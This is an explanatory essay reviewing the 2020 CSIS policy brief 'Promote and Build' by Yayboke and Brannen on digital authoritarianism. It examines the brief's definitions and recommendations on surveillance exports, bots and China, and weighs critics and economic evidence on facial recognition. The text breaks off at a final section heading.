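# "Promote and Build": the 2020 CSIS strategy on digital authoritarianism by Erol Yayboke and Samuel Brannen

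## What is the brief, who wrote it, and how does it define the problem?

Digital authoritarianism is, roughly, the use of the internet and related technology to tighten political control. *Promote and Build: A Strategic Approach to Digital Authoritarianism* is a policy brief of about eleven pages on how democracies should respond to it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it on 15 October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic and less than three weeks before a US presidential election. Erol Yayboke and Samuel Brannen, who wrote the brief, argue that the United States and its allies have been responding to authoritarian uses of technology one threat at a time, and that this cannot work. They want democracies to "promote" resilience, the ability of a society and its institutions to withstand digital repression, disinformation and interference.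 They also want democracies to "build" an alternative that other countries would choose over what authoritarian states offer.

The brief covers many topics for its length. Artificial intelligence is one of them, along with election interference, surveillance cameras, telecoms equipment, encryption and social media bots.

### The authors and their method

Yayboke came to the subject from international development. He was then deputy director of CSIS's Project on Prosperity and Development. According to CSIS (2021), he had earlier managed programmes and research at Harvard and worked in Iraq, Afghanistan, South Sudan and the Somali Region of Ethiopia. His previous work for CSIS includes a task force report on refugees and displaced people, Yayboke and Milner's *Confronting the Global Forced Migration Crisis* (2018).

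Brannen came from security and forecasting. He led the Risk and Foresight Group, a CSIS team that uses scenarios, simulations and games to think about the future. In January 2020 he presented *Twin Pillars*, a report he wrote with Haig, Schmidt and Hicks on how the US government handles emerging technologies. They judged the federal record mixed at best and inadequate to the scale of the problem. In *The Age of Mass Protests*, another report from the group that year, Haig, Schmidt and Brannen complained that Washington treated each wave of protest abroad as an anomaly, missed the trend, and so failed to push back against the spread of authoritarian tactics. The brief makes much the same complaint about technology.

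Yayboke and Brannen acknowledge a "significant contribution" from Sundar R. Ramanujam. Both authors took new roles within a year. Yayboke began directing a new CSIS project on fragile states and migration, and Brannen became deputy assistant secretary of defense for plans and posture, as AFCEA reported in July 2021.

To prepare the brief, CSIS met twice with a bipartisan group of experts from government and the private sector, in late spring and early summer 2020. The group discussed current trends at one meeting and likely future trends at the other. CSIS supplemented these discussions with desk research. It wanted recommendations that the US government could adopt quickly and both parties could accept.

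Yayboke and Brannen write that officials in Washington and other capitals already understand digital authoritarianism, and that experts have documented and diagnosed it thoroughly. Republicans, Democrats and US allies broadly agree about it. Yet it keeps growing, and the authors say it is accelerating in virtually every country on Earth, though they don't quantify this. They blame the lack of a consistent, collective strategy among democracies. Governments counter each new tool separately, but the tools keep changing, so democracies end up in a race they cannot win.

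That explanation is plausible, but the method behind it is weak. Two expert discussions can show what well-informed people believe, but not that piecemeal responses caused the growth. Better and cheaper products may account for some of it. Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, expected these improvements alone to increase demand for Chinese surveillance systems. That demand would challenge even a well-coordinated Western strategy.

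### Two definitions

For Yayboke and Brannen, digital authoritarianism is what happens when "leaders with authoritarian tendencies" use the internet and similar tools to make people trust public institutions less, to tighten their hold on society and politics, or to erode civil liberties. A leader may pursue one of these aims or several at once.

Yayboke and Brannen list trust first because they think the whole contest is about it. They quote their CSIS colleague Suzanne Spaulding, who argues that Vladimir Putin attacks confidence in courts and the media so that citizens will give up on the idea of truth and disengage from politics. On this view, a disinformation campaign counts as digital authoritarianism even if it involves no censorship or surveillance.

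This makes the definition broad and heavily dependent on the phrase "authoritarian tendencies". An opposition politician who exposes real corruption among judges online also lowers trust in a public institution. Only the leader's character separates that case from the ones Yayboke and Brannen have in mind. They offer no test of character, but they briefly describe politicians who sow doubt about institutions to gain power and who reject the legitimacy of anyone who would judge them on their record.

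The Brookings definition, published fourteen months earlier, is narrower. Polyakova and Meserole apply the term only to "authoritarian regimes" that use digital technology to watch, repress and manipulate people at home or abroad. In their account, democracies appear as targets of manipulation and as home to some of the firms that supply repressive governments. Their definition excludes a governing party in a democracy that uses the same methods on its own voters. Yayboke and Brannen include such a party by referring to "leaders with authoritarian tendencies" instead of "regimes".

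### The four challenges

With the wider definition in hand, Yayboke and Brannen divide the problem into four overlapping challenges.

One is use within autocracies such as China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, where AI, facial recognition and internet-connected devices have made it easier to watch and control individuals. Polyakova and Meserole describe Xinjiang, in western China, where police at checkpoints frequently collect DNA and eye scans from Uighurs and may force them to install spyware on their phones. Between checkpoints, the authorities can track vehicles through a compulsory navigation system that runs on China's own satellites.

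Authoritarian governments also use their tools abroad, to monitor people and weaken adversaries. Russia runs open outlets such as RT and Sputnik alongside covert online operations. According to Polyakova and Meserole, it aims to weaken other societies from within by polarising them. Yayboke and Brannen place such operations in the "gray zone", meaning hostile state activity that goes beyond routine diplomacy but stays short of open war.

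Authoritarian governments also export these tools to similar regimes, which earns money and strengthens ties. Venezuela's government hired the Chinese company ZTE to build a national identity card, a payment system and a database that links people's transactions to their birthdays and social media accounts. Polyakova and Meserole report that at least 18 countries were using Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems by 2019. Yayboke and Brannen add that companies in democracies sell tools of control to unfree countries. *Digital Authoritarianism*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, names France, the United States, Germany and Japan as both sellers and users of such technology.

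The remaining challenge is adoption within democracies, by political parties, interest groups and private companies. Yayboke and Brannen describe parties, without naming any, that combine disinformation with targeted advertising, using commercial data on individual citizens. One example is the Philippines under its elected president, Rodrigo Duterte. In September 2020, Facebook took down hundreds of accounts with links to China, the Philippine armed forces and Duterte's social media strategist (Center for a New American Security, 2020). Facebook had also funded CSIS research on digital authoritarianism.

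Yayboke and Brannen rank this challenge as the gravest of the four because they think digital authoritarianism is consuming democracies, and only democracies can stop it. They are ranking by strategic consequence. Xinjiang would surely come first if the measure were human suffering, since Polyakova and Meserole estimate that up to one million people are in its camps, centres and prisons.

The premise that only democracies can stop digital authoritarianism also needs some qualification. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, its regulator blocked at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banking and news sites, but still failed to block the app. Russians in several cities demonstrated in support of Telegram, which shows that people inside an autocracy can resist. But Telegram stayed up partly by routing its data through Amazon's and Google's cloud services,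 and Polyakova and Meserole note that both American companies then gave in to Moscow's demand to clamp down on the technique. The episode therefore supports Yayboke and Brannen's worry about democracies more than their premise.

The pandemic made that worry more pressing because many countries were relaxing privacy rules to deal with the emergency. Yayboke and Brannen expected authoritarians to keep whatever new control they gained. They say less about governments that expand surveillance without wanting to control anyone, and their definition works less well for them.

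### Does it take an authoritarian?

The definition refers to leaders, but the fourth challenge includes companies and interest groups, which don't fit that definition well. A firm that collects personal data to sell advertising does so for revenue, and few people would say its executives have authoritarian tendencies. Yayboke and Brannen partly address this mismatch by treating companies as suppliers. They observe that authoritarian-minded politicians have sometimes been more adept than others at using data that firms had already gathered. This explains the inclusion of firms whose data ends up in a campaign, but not of firms that erode privacy with no politician involved, which the wording of the fourth challenge also seems to cover.

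Yayboke and Brannen's loose use of the term is common. In *Digital authoritarianism*, a systematic review of the academic literature, Roberts and Oosterom found that much of it uses the term and its near-synonyms without a clear definition.

The fullest criticism comes from James Pearson, of the political science department at the University of Amsterdam, in *Defining Digital Authoritarianism* (2024). He considers Yayboke and Brannen's definition, and a similar one by the scholar Steven Feldstein, a significant improvement on the Brookings version because they also cover authoritarian practices in hybrid and democratic systems. His main example of what Brookings would miss is Putin's Russia, which is odd because Polyakova and Meserole treat Russia as a leading case. He objects that all these definitions are "intention-based", meaning that each requires a politically repressive agent who deliberately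 exploits technology for authoritarian ends. In the CSIS wording, the leader uses technology *to* lower trust, increase control or undermine liberties.

Pearson's leading counterexample is Smittestopp, the contact-tracing app that Norway introduced during the pandemic. The app continuously recorded users' GPS locations and their contacts with other people, and uploaded the location data to a central server. No one seriously suspects the Norwegian government of wanting to repress its citizens, but Pearson still thinks such a system promotes authoritarianism in two ways. It creates infrastructure that a later, less benign government could use. In the meantime, people who believe that someone could one day inspect their movements may stay away from a protest, a gay bar or a dissenting political meeting, even though these are all legal. Pearson points out that Feldstein discusses the app in a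 book on digital repression, although it doesn't meet Feldstein's own definition.

Pearson therefore proposes a "promotion-based" definition, under which digital authoritarianism is any situation in which digital technologies systematically promote authoritarian politics, whether or not anyone intends them to. This covers Norway's app and social media algorithms that steer users towards extreme content for profit. It even covers loneliness from heavy use of games and social media, because he thinks it makes people easier for authoritarian movements to recruit.

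Pearson also cites the CSIS brief as evidence that experts already treat well-meant policies as digital authoritarianism. Yayboke and Brannen warn democracies against building "digital walls", such as broad bans on foreign apps, because China could use them as an excuse for its own. Pearson reads too much into this warning, since a policy can give authoritarians an excuse without being authoritarian itself. Yayboke and Brannen also allow that some bans may be necessary for national security.

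The Norwegian case is also more complicated than Pearson suggests. He treats the government's swift withdrawal of the app after a critical Amnesty International report as evidence of its good intentions. According to Amnesty International's *Norway* (2020), the halt came hours before it published its analysis, although it had shared the findings with the authorities on 2 June. The more direct pressure came from Norway's data protection regulator, which had given notice of a temporary ban. Its reasons appear in *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), which the European Data Protection Board republished. Only about 14 percent of people aged 16 and over were using the app, infection rates were low, and the health institute had not shown why it needed GPS data when other countries managed with Bluetooth. Users also could not agree to contact tracing without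 agreeing to research use of their data.

The health institute suspended the app on 15 June 2020. Its director general, Camilla Stoltenberg, said the institute disagreed with the regulator's evaluation but would delete the data anyway, Healthcare IT News reported in *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* adds that an expert group under the health ministry had recommended changes and that parliament had demanded them. A replacement app followed in December. Norwegians were protected by institutions that could overrule a well-meaning agency, and such institutions barely figure in either definition.

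One good reason to keep intention in the definition comes from Pearson, who treats intentional and unintentional digital authoritarianism as separate types because they need different remedies. Sanctions might deter a government that means to repress people, but they would be pointless against Norway, where showing the government what its app was doing should be enough. Any strategy that includes penalties, as the CSIS one does, must distinguish between these cases.

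Pearson's line between unintentional and intentional cases is harder to defend. He counts an unintentional case as intentional once the actor learns of the harm and carries on. Suppose the Norwegian institute had won its argument with the regulator and kept the app running. It would have known about the risks, but it would still have been trying to trace infections. Pearson's rule ignores the difference between knowing about a side effect and wanting it, so it would put the institute in the same category as the police in Xinjiang.

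The definition is also too broad. It covers so much of modern life, including lonely gamers, that a government could not build a foreign policy around it. There is also little evidence that Smittestopp itself promoted authoritarian politics. Pearson cites research showing that surveillance in general makes people censor themselves, but for contact-tracing apps he can say only that researchers think this effect is likely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI systems, takes a narrower approach that may be more useful. It argues that the technology does not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable for them.

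Pearson's argument is stronger where motives are hard to prove. Bahrain also had an invasive contact-tracing app, and outsiders cannot be sure whether its government wanted to protect people or watch them. The Brookings authors would single out regimes that "routinely and purposefully" carry out mass surveillance without adequate safeguards. This partly solves the problem, because outsiders can at least check whether the surveillance is routine and safeguards are missing, then infer the purpose.

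Pearson's argument is strongest on private companies. Pearson cites Feldstein, who reports that Facebook's internal research found its own recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of the times users joined extremist groups. The company built those tools to hold attention and sell advertising. Yayboke and Brannen include the conduct of private companies in their fourth challenge, but a case like this fits Pearson's definition much more easily than theirs.

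## What does the brief recommend, and does its argument hold together?

Yayboke and Brannen argue for their strategy in three steps. They first say that piecemeal responses trap democracies in an "unwinnable offense–defense race". They then argue that the tools of digital authoritarianism serve an overall vision and strategy. The CSIS brief concludes that democracies need a strategy of their own, one that blunts the tools and also builds an alternative that reduces authoritarian influence over time.

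Calling the race "unwinnable" is an overstatement. Email providers will never eliminate spam, but their filters keep it tolerable, so an endless race can still be worth the effort. Yayboke and Brannen also recommend many tactical countermeasures, so their real position is the more defensible one that tactics are not enough.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* (2020), published five months before the brief, offers an alternative to the second step. It argues that authoritarian governments turn to technology mainly out of insecurity. Foreign ideas and open communications threaten their survival, so they control both out of necessity more than choice. If so, no offer from Washington will persuade Beijing or Tehran to loosen its control at home.

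The strategy can withstand this objection because its offer is mainly for other countries. Yayboke and Brannen have in mind governments that must choose between growth on authoritarian terms and no growth, and which could respond to a better offer whatever Beijing's motives are. The second step works less well for politicians inside democracies, whom Yayboke and Brannen call opportunists. A candidate who uses bots is probably not carrying out anyone's grand strategy, and wouldn't obviously stop using them because of a rival vision.

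### Four components

Yayboke and Brannen want the strategy to reflect the four challenges, but they don't pair each challenge with a component. The closest fit is this:

| Component | Challenge it mainly answers | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthen democracy and human rights at home | Adoption within democracies | 1 |
| Promote free and secure communication in and around authoritarian states | Use within autocracies | 8 |
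| Build tactical and strategic resilience | Use against adversaries | 8 |
| Build alternatives and coalitions | Export to similar regimes | 11 |

The fit is loose. Limits on surveillance exports, for example, are the most direct answer to the export challenge, but they appear under resilience.

In its only recommendation on democracy at home, "Promote and Build" urges US political leaders to reject all foreign intervention in elections, support the right to vote, refrain from spreading conspiracies, commit to peaceful transfers of power and avoid praising authoritarians. It proposes no way to make leaders do this, including those who most need the advice and are least likely to follow it.

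Much of the argument still depends on this recommendation, because Yayboke and Brannen doubt that the United States has the moral standing to lead. They ask whether the ruler of Belarus, whom they accuse of stealing an election, would take "deep concern" seriously from an American government that had not committed to accepting the result of its own election and had sent unidentified federal agents against protesters. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in December 2020 that disputes over the US election and transition had undercut American messaging abroad.

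### Encryption and existing aid programmes

The second component first addresses people who live under or close to authoritarian rule. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the people in the conversation can read it, which lets protesters in Minsk organise without the police reading their messages. Yayboke and Brannen want encryption policies that protect "rights and safety" everywhere, especially in countries at risk of becoming more authoritarian.

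That phrase leaves the main dispute open, because police forces also appeal to safety when they ask for a "back door", a deliberate weakness that lets them read encrypted messages. Yayboke and Brannen don't take a side. Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog, urged US lawmakers to resist back doors in its *Policy Recommendations* (2020), which came out a day before the brief.

Several other recommendations rely on programmes that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) already ran. Yayboke and Brannen want the government to fund and use USAID's Digital Ecosystem Fund, which makes targeted investments in open and secure digital services. They would also extend the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, a capacity-building programme that began in 2018, from the Indo-Pacific to every region under threat. Using existing programmes saves time, but Yayboke and Brannen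 name no sums and don't assess how well the programmes had worked, even though they say digital authoritarianism was still accelerating.

"Promote and Build" also recommends including democracy and human rights experts in cybersecurity work, so that the response to digital authoritarianism does not itself infringe people's rights. This modest idea matters for some of the recommendations on resilience.

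### Surveillance exports

Governments control exports by banning particular sales or requiring the seller to get a licence first, according to Freedom House's *Export Controls Fact Sheet* (2024). Yayboke and Brannen recommend restrictions on selling sophisticated surveillance tools to "unfree countries". They would also require companies that export dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or repressive uses, to report on how their products affect human rights.

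Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2020* (2020) contains almost the same sentence, with more detail. Freedom House calls for restricting sales to any country it rates Partly Free or Not Free, and for annual reports that list the destination countries, the checks a company made before selling, any abuses that followed and what the company did about them. Yayboke and Brannen don't say how to decide which countries are unfree, who would receive the reports or what the reports should contain.

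Compulsory reporting would still have been a real change. On 30 September 2020 the State Department published a framework to help US companies judge whether a foreign government might misuse a surveillance product. It was particularly useful for sales that needed no export licence, according to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), but companies could ignore it. They also faced little public scrutiny. Wagner (2021) writes in *Whose Politics?* that dual-use exports attract so little debate partly because governments and companies settle them in private.

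The missing details matter a great deal, as Europe's experience shows. A 2021 European Union regulation directs member states to consider the risk of repression before they license surveillance exports, and to report their decisions for publication. For Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026), researchers requested records from all 27 member states. Nearly half of the countries that had sent data to the European Commission also gave it to the researchers. The records include exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan in 2022, and of interception systems from Poland to Rwanda in 2023.

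The Commission collects the figures in a way that hides which technology went where. It told Human Rights Watch that more detail might reveal the exporters' identities because so few companies export these products. It also said that member states alone are responsible for licensing decisions. A rule like the one Yayboke and Brannen propose can therefore exist in law while the sales continue and the public learns little about them.

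### Fines over bots

Yayboke and Brannen want the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to censure or fine social media companies that fail to disclose and deal with bots, which are automated accounts that pretend to be people. They take the idea from the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein.

Under an earlier version of the bill, described in Nextgov's *Feinstein bill bans bots* (2018), platforms would have had to make users disclose on their profiles that an account is automated, develop a process for finding and verifying bots, and take "reasonable" steps against impersonation. The 2019 version would let the FTC enforce the disclosure rules and would bar candidates, campaigns and political groups from using bots at all, The Washington Times (2019) reported.

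The ban on campaign bots is one of the few measures in the brief that would bind American politicians. The disclosure rule is harder to apply because someone must decide what a bot is. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *New Bill Would Ban Internet Bots Speech* that Congress would leave this to the FTC and tell it to define bots broadly enough to cover future technology. Ordinary software for scheduling posts might then count as a bot. A narrower definition could fix that, but under either definition a campaign could still pay people to post the same falsehoods by hand.

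### Who would run the strategy?

Yayboke and Brannen want the president to issue a policy directive, a formal instruction to federal agencies, within the first 100 days of the new administration. The directive would make advancing democracy abroad a priority and declare democratic and human rights principles part of the national interest. A government strategy on democracy would follow, drawing on lessons from Estonia and Taiwan. A White House body would coordinate the agencies, led by a senior director of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy.

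Three weeks before the brief was published, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found fault with a similar arrangement. Its report, *Cybersecurity* (2020), examined the 2018 National Cyber Strategy and its implementation plan. The White House had abolished its cybersecurity coordinator in May 2018 and passed the duties to an NSC senior director, and GAO could not tell who was ultimately responsible for holding agencies to the plan. It advised Congress to consider creating a White House post with real authority, for example over budgets, and Congress created one for cybersecurity in January 2021. Yayboke and Brannen ask that their senior director have "the power to counter digital authoritarianism", but they don't mention budgets or say what happens when an agency refuses.

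GAO also expects a national strategy to assess risks, measure progress and identify resources. Of the cyber plan's 191 activities, 46 lacked goals and timelines, and the plan didn't identify the resources needed for 160. The brief does worse by these standards. None of its 28 recommendations has a cost estimate or a measure of success, only a few have a date, and Yayboke and Brannen don't rank them.

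It would be unfair to expect a budget from a short brief whose purpose is to set a direction. Yayboke and Brannen also ask the government to write the full strategy, and officials could add the costs then. The lack of priorities is harder to excuse in a brief intended to offer "readily achievable" recommendations. A new president with 100 days needs to know which of the 28 to do first. Without priorities, agencies could easily pick the ones they like and continue the piecemeal response that the brief was meant to replace.

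### A coalition of companies

Yayboke and Brannen suggest exploring a coalition against digital authoritarianism led by the private sector, similar to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced that forum in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *Who We Are*.

Its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images. Once one company identifies a terrorist image, the others can recognise copies without examining each from scratch. Companies added 200,000 pieces of content in the first two years, according to the Open Rights Group's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*. They first limited the database to groups on the United Nations terrorism list but dropped that limit in 2019.

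This method would not transfer easily. A fingerprint can identify a copy of a known video, but surveillance and political manipulation are forms of conduct that leave no single file to match. The terrorism forum also began with an official list of targets. No comparable list of digital authoritarians exists, so companies would have to judge the governments of countries where they sell advertising.

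Yayboke and Brannen could reply that they want the cooperation but not the database. Companies could warn one another about influence operations or agree on how to answer government demands for data. Even then, someone outside the industry would need a say. The forum became an independent organisation with governments on an advisory committee (Homeland Security Today, *Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube Overhaul Counterterrorism Efforts for Christchurch Call*). But its founding companies still sit on the operating board, where the committee's chair has no vote.

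### Artificial intelligence

Three of the 28 recommendations mention AI. One is to invest in countermeasures, "including explainable algorithms, AI, and privacy-preserving machine learning". An explainable algorithm lets people see why it reached a result, so someone flagged as a risk can contest the decision. Privacy-preserving machine learning trains a system without exposing the personal records it learns from, for instance by leaving the data on people's phones. Yayboke and Brannen don't define either term or say what the "AI" in the list would do.

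These techniques mainly help institutions that want to restrain themselves, and would not hinder a government willing to watch people without giving reasons. A democratic city could require its police to buy only explainable systems, and a company that never gathers personal records in one place has less to hand over to a government.

Another recommendation concerns demand for surveillance technology, including AI, from police and security forces in democratic and "quasi-democratic" countries. CNAS (2020) had given evidence of this demand in September, when it reported that democracies were also expanding digital surveillance in the name of public safety, though amid open debate about its limits. Yayboke and Brannen include these buyers and so avoid treating surveillance as something only autocracies want.

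Yayboke and Brannen propose the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a template for rules on using AI. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims should have a remedy. The State Department's September guidance had already applied them to surveillance exports, though only as voluntary advice, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). The principles can guide a company deciding whether to sell a facial recognition system, but they offer less help with a police force deciding whether to use one, which is the problem Yayboke and Brannen raise. Freedom House addressed police use directly by calling for a moratorium on facial recognition in law enforcement and other sensitive areas.

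The last of the three recommendations is for clearer multilateral frameworks and norms on AI and human rights. Yayboke and Brannen don't propose a specific norm or a forum for negotiating one.

### The gravest challenge

Yayboke and Brannen rank adoption within democracies as the most serious challenge, but the component that addresses it contains only one of the 28 recommendations. The neglect is somewhat less severe than that count suggests, because other recommendations also apply. The ban on campaign bots would restrain domestic politicians too, as would any effective limits on police surveillance, and another recommendation would add digital authoritarianism to state and local civic education. If the United States did restore trust in its elections and press, that might also achieve more than the other 27 recommendations combined.

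The larger problem is that Yayboke and Brannen recommend no privacy law and no rules for targeted advertising, even though they call disinformation combined with such advertising "a powerful political weapon". Freedom House called for a federal privacy law. In its earlier report, it also backed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to extend disclosure rules to online political advertising.

Yayboke and Brannen may have left these out simply because they were foreign policy specialists and wrote more about what they knew. They may also have wanted proposals that both parties could accept quickly, but the bots bill they endorse doesn't fit that explanation well. Feinstein introduced it on 16 July 2019, and it went to a Senate committee the same day. ProPublica's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists no further action.

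### Reports to intelligence agencies

One proposed defence could damage the liberties the strategy is supposed to protect. Yayboke and Brannen would require social media companies to report foreign disinformation and propaganda to "relevant governmental and intelligence agencies". Foreign campaigns succeed when local people repeat their messages, so a report on a Russian operation may well include posts by Americans who believed its claims.

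Congress had considered a similar duty in 2015, when Feinstein proposed that internet companies report apparent "terrorist activity" to the authorities. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Calls on Senate Judiciary Committee to Oppose Requiring Reporting of Online* (2015) warned that companies would report too much to stay within the law, and that innocent people would come under scrutiny with no limits on how the government used the information. The ACLU's *Coalition letter opposing S. 2372* (2015), from civil liberties groups and trade associations, predicted a chilling effect on speech.

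The comparison is inexact because companies can describe a foreign campaign without naming the people who shared its posts, and because "foreign efforts" is a narrower category than "terrorist activity". Freedom House proposed much the same reporting duty in 2020, with safeguards. Under its proposal, the government would choose carefully which companies must report and what data they submit, and the agency receiving the reports would publish the findings while protecting users' privacy. The human rights experts whom Yayboke and Brannen want in cybersecurity work might insist on similar terms.

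So safeguards would prevent the conflict, but Yayboke and Brannen do not include them. This is surprising, since they had just described a US government that used unidentified agents against protesters. They would trust that government's intelligence agencies, and those of later governments, with a new stream of information about online speech.

### Facebook's gift

The brief ends with a disclosure that CSIS received a financial gift from Facebook to support research on digital authoritarianism. CSIS repeated the disclosure on the web page for the brief's launch webinar on 16 October 2020. Neither notice gives the amount. CSIS takes no policy positions as an institution and attributes the views in the brief to the authors alone.

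Several recommendations suited Facebook. It owned WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging service, so it had an interest in strong encryption. It was also suing an exporter of dual-use technology, as Wagner notes, so it might well have welcomed limits on such exports. The proposed company-led coalition would follow a model Facebook had helped create. "Promote and Build" also proposes testing all foreign platforms for their potential to spy, which would burden TikTok but not its American rivals.

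Others would have cost the company money or limited its freedom. The FTC could fine it over bots, and it would have to report foreign influence campaigns and share more information with outside researchers. Internet companies had fought the 2015 reporting duty. In the Internet Association's *Joint Letter on Terrorist Activities Reporting*, three industry groups told Senate leaders that the duty would flood the government with data and make real threats harder to find. Yayboke and Brannen also write that technology companies present themselves as neutral while changing their internal rules partly to head off regulation, and they consider it legitimate to ask whether these companies have become too powerful.

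The recommendations therefore don't look like a sponsor's wish list. Facebook, which made its money from advertising based on personal data, would have benefited most from the lack of any proposal on privacy or targeted advertising. Nothing shows that the gift caused this omission, and the brief's foreign policy focus could explain it just as well.

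## How does the brief treat China's model of governing technology?

In the CSIS brief, Yayboke and Brannen mention China often but treat it as one of several autocracies. They group it with Russia and Iran as champions of a new international order that is eroding the post-war one. They also say it exports tools of control and advocates a fragmented internet under state control. Only three of their 28 recommendations name China or Chinese companies.

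Much of what Yayboke and Brannen write about China concerns American policy. By October 2020, Huawei, ZTE, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Hikvision all faced punitive US measures, which they describe as a response to "real or perceived" threats. They call this approach "digital whack-a-mole" and worry that it could lead to a "tech divorce" between the two countries. They also think it could stifle American innovation, close off a large export market and distract the United States from working with its allies.

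Other writers also avoided focusing only on China. Steven Feldstein called China a challenge "but not the only challenge" in an essay for the same series as *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (Weiss, 2020).

### What the brief leaves out

Yayboke and Brannen do not explain how China governs technology. They mention neither Xinjiang nor social credit, a collection of schemes that rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. Both topics were familiar in Washington. CNAS (2020) warned in February that the Chinese Communist Party was building a future of mass surveillance and social credit scores and rapidly exporting the tools.

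China's surveillance system dates back to the "Golden Shield" of 1998, according to Weber (2025) in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that supports democracy abroad. The Golden Shield was a national plan for digital surveillance that included the censorship system now known as the Great Firewall. Chinese cities have since added cameras that recognise faces and "city brains", which combine many streams of data to track activity. In *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, the Council on Foreign Relations also describes social media monitoring and a huge DNA collection programme, but notes that the party leaves room for a good deal of online discussion. According to CNAS (2020), the authorities in Xinjiang use big data to look for departures from "normal" behaviour among Muslims.

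China's laws matter as much as the equipment. A 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation and citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services. China has since extended its controls to AI through rules issued in 2022 and 2023. AI systems must "reflect socialist core values", and developers must register public products and pass a security assessment before release, as Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS.

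A short brief about several countries could reasonably skip most of this history. But leaving out the 2017 law is a serious omission, because the law is the main reason for treating a Chinese supplier differently from a Swedish or Korean one. Readers cannot judge Yayboke and Brannen's advice on Huawei and TikTok without knowing about it.

### Bans on Huawei and TikTok

Yayboke and Brannen recommend banning a company such as Huawei or an app such as TikTok or WeChat only in response to a specific security threat, so that China and others don't gain an excuse to build "digital walls" of their own. They want governments to advance "principles or norms, not specific companies or nationalities".

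The worry that American bans give other governments an excuse for their own controls is weak in China's case, because Beijing started on the Great Firewall two decades before Washington tried to ban a Chinese app. It is stronger for countries that are still deciding how to govern the internet. Weber reports that Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia are pursuing gateways that would send all international internet traffic through a point the government controls. Officials there could easily cite an American ban in their defence.

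The harder problem is deciding what counts as a specific threat, and Yayboke and Brannen don't say which standard they would use. If the 2017 law is enough, every Chinese company falls under the exception and the rule has no effect. If it isn't, governments must wait for evidence of spying, which may come very late. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a CNAS report on China's technology exports, describes such a delay at the African Union's headquarters, which Chinese firms had built and equipped. In 2018, staff discovered that the building had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night for more than five years.

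Yayboke and Brannen don't stick to their emphasis on norms over nationalities. Their proposed spying tests would apply only to foreign platforms, and they want an alternative specifically to Chinese digital infrastructure (the networks, equipment and data centres that digital services run on).

### Technical standards

Yayboke and Brannen also want the United States to compete in standards-setting bodies, which agree the technical rules that let equipment and networks work together. They are most concerned about the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency where they say China is trying to fragment the internet. They probably mean "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Huawei and its Chinese partners had recently promoted there. They urge democracies to use political capital to resist such changes and to contest the ITU's leadership elections.

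Later evidence supports the general concern. Remler writes that Chinese guidelines set a target of shaping at least 20 international AI standards. Remler also writes that Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main venue for governing AI because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations.

But Yayboke and Brannen's list of standards bodies is strange. Besides the ITU, it includes the World Trade Organization, which makes trade rules, and the World Internet Conference, which China has hosted since 2014 and where officials and executives discuss internet policy, not technical standards. The list leaves out the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols, and 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. They say the list is incomplete, but that doesn't explain why the conference is on it.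 American participation in the conference could also lend prestige to a forum that Beijing uses to promote state control of the internet.

### Does surveillance technology help autocrats?

Yayboke and Brannen assume that AI and facial recognition strengthen authoritarian governments, and that exporting these tools spreads the benefit. Economists have since tested both assumptions with data ending in 2020 and 2021.

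On the first point, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 reported episodes of unrest and the software releases of 7,837 facial recognition firms. It found that police buy the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

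It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because police buy more where they expect more protest. To get around this, the economists tested whether weather that makes protests more likely had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

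This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each place isn't random, so some other feature of heavily equipped police forces could explain part of the result. The unrest data also come from news reports, which police forces that are good at stopping protests may also be good at suppressing. The economists did find similar levels of unrest in reports from Radio Free Asia, and similar effects for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's stability.

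They also found that police contracts helped the companies. A firm that won its first contract from a police force or other security agency in an area with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Domestic repression therefore seems to have helped create the export industry that worries Yayboke and Brannen.

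### Do exports spread authoritarian control?

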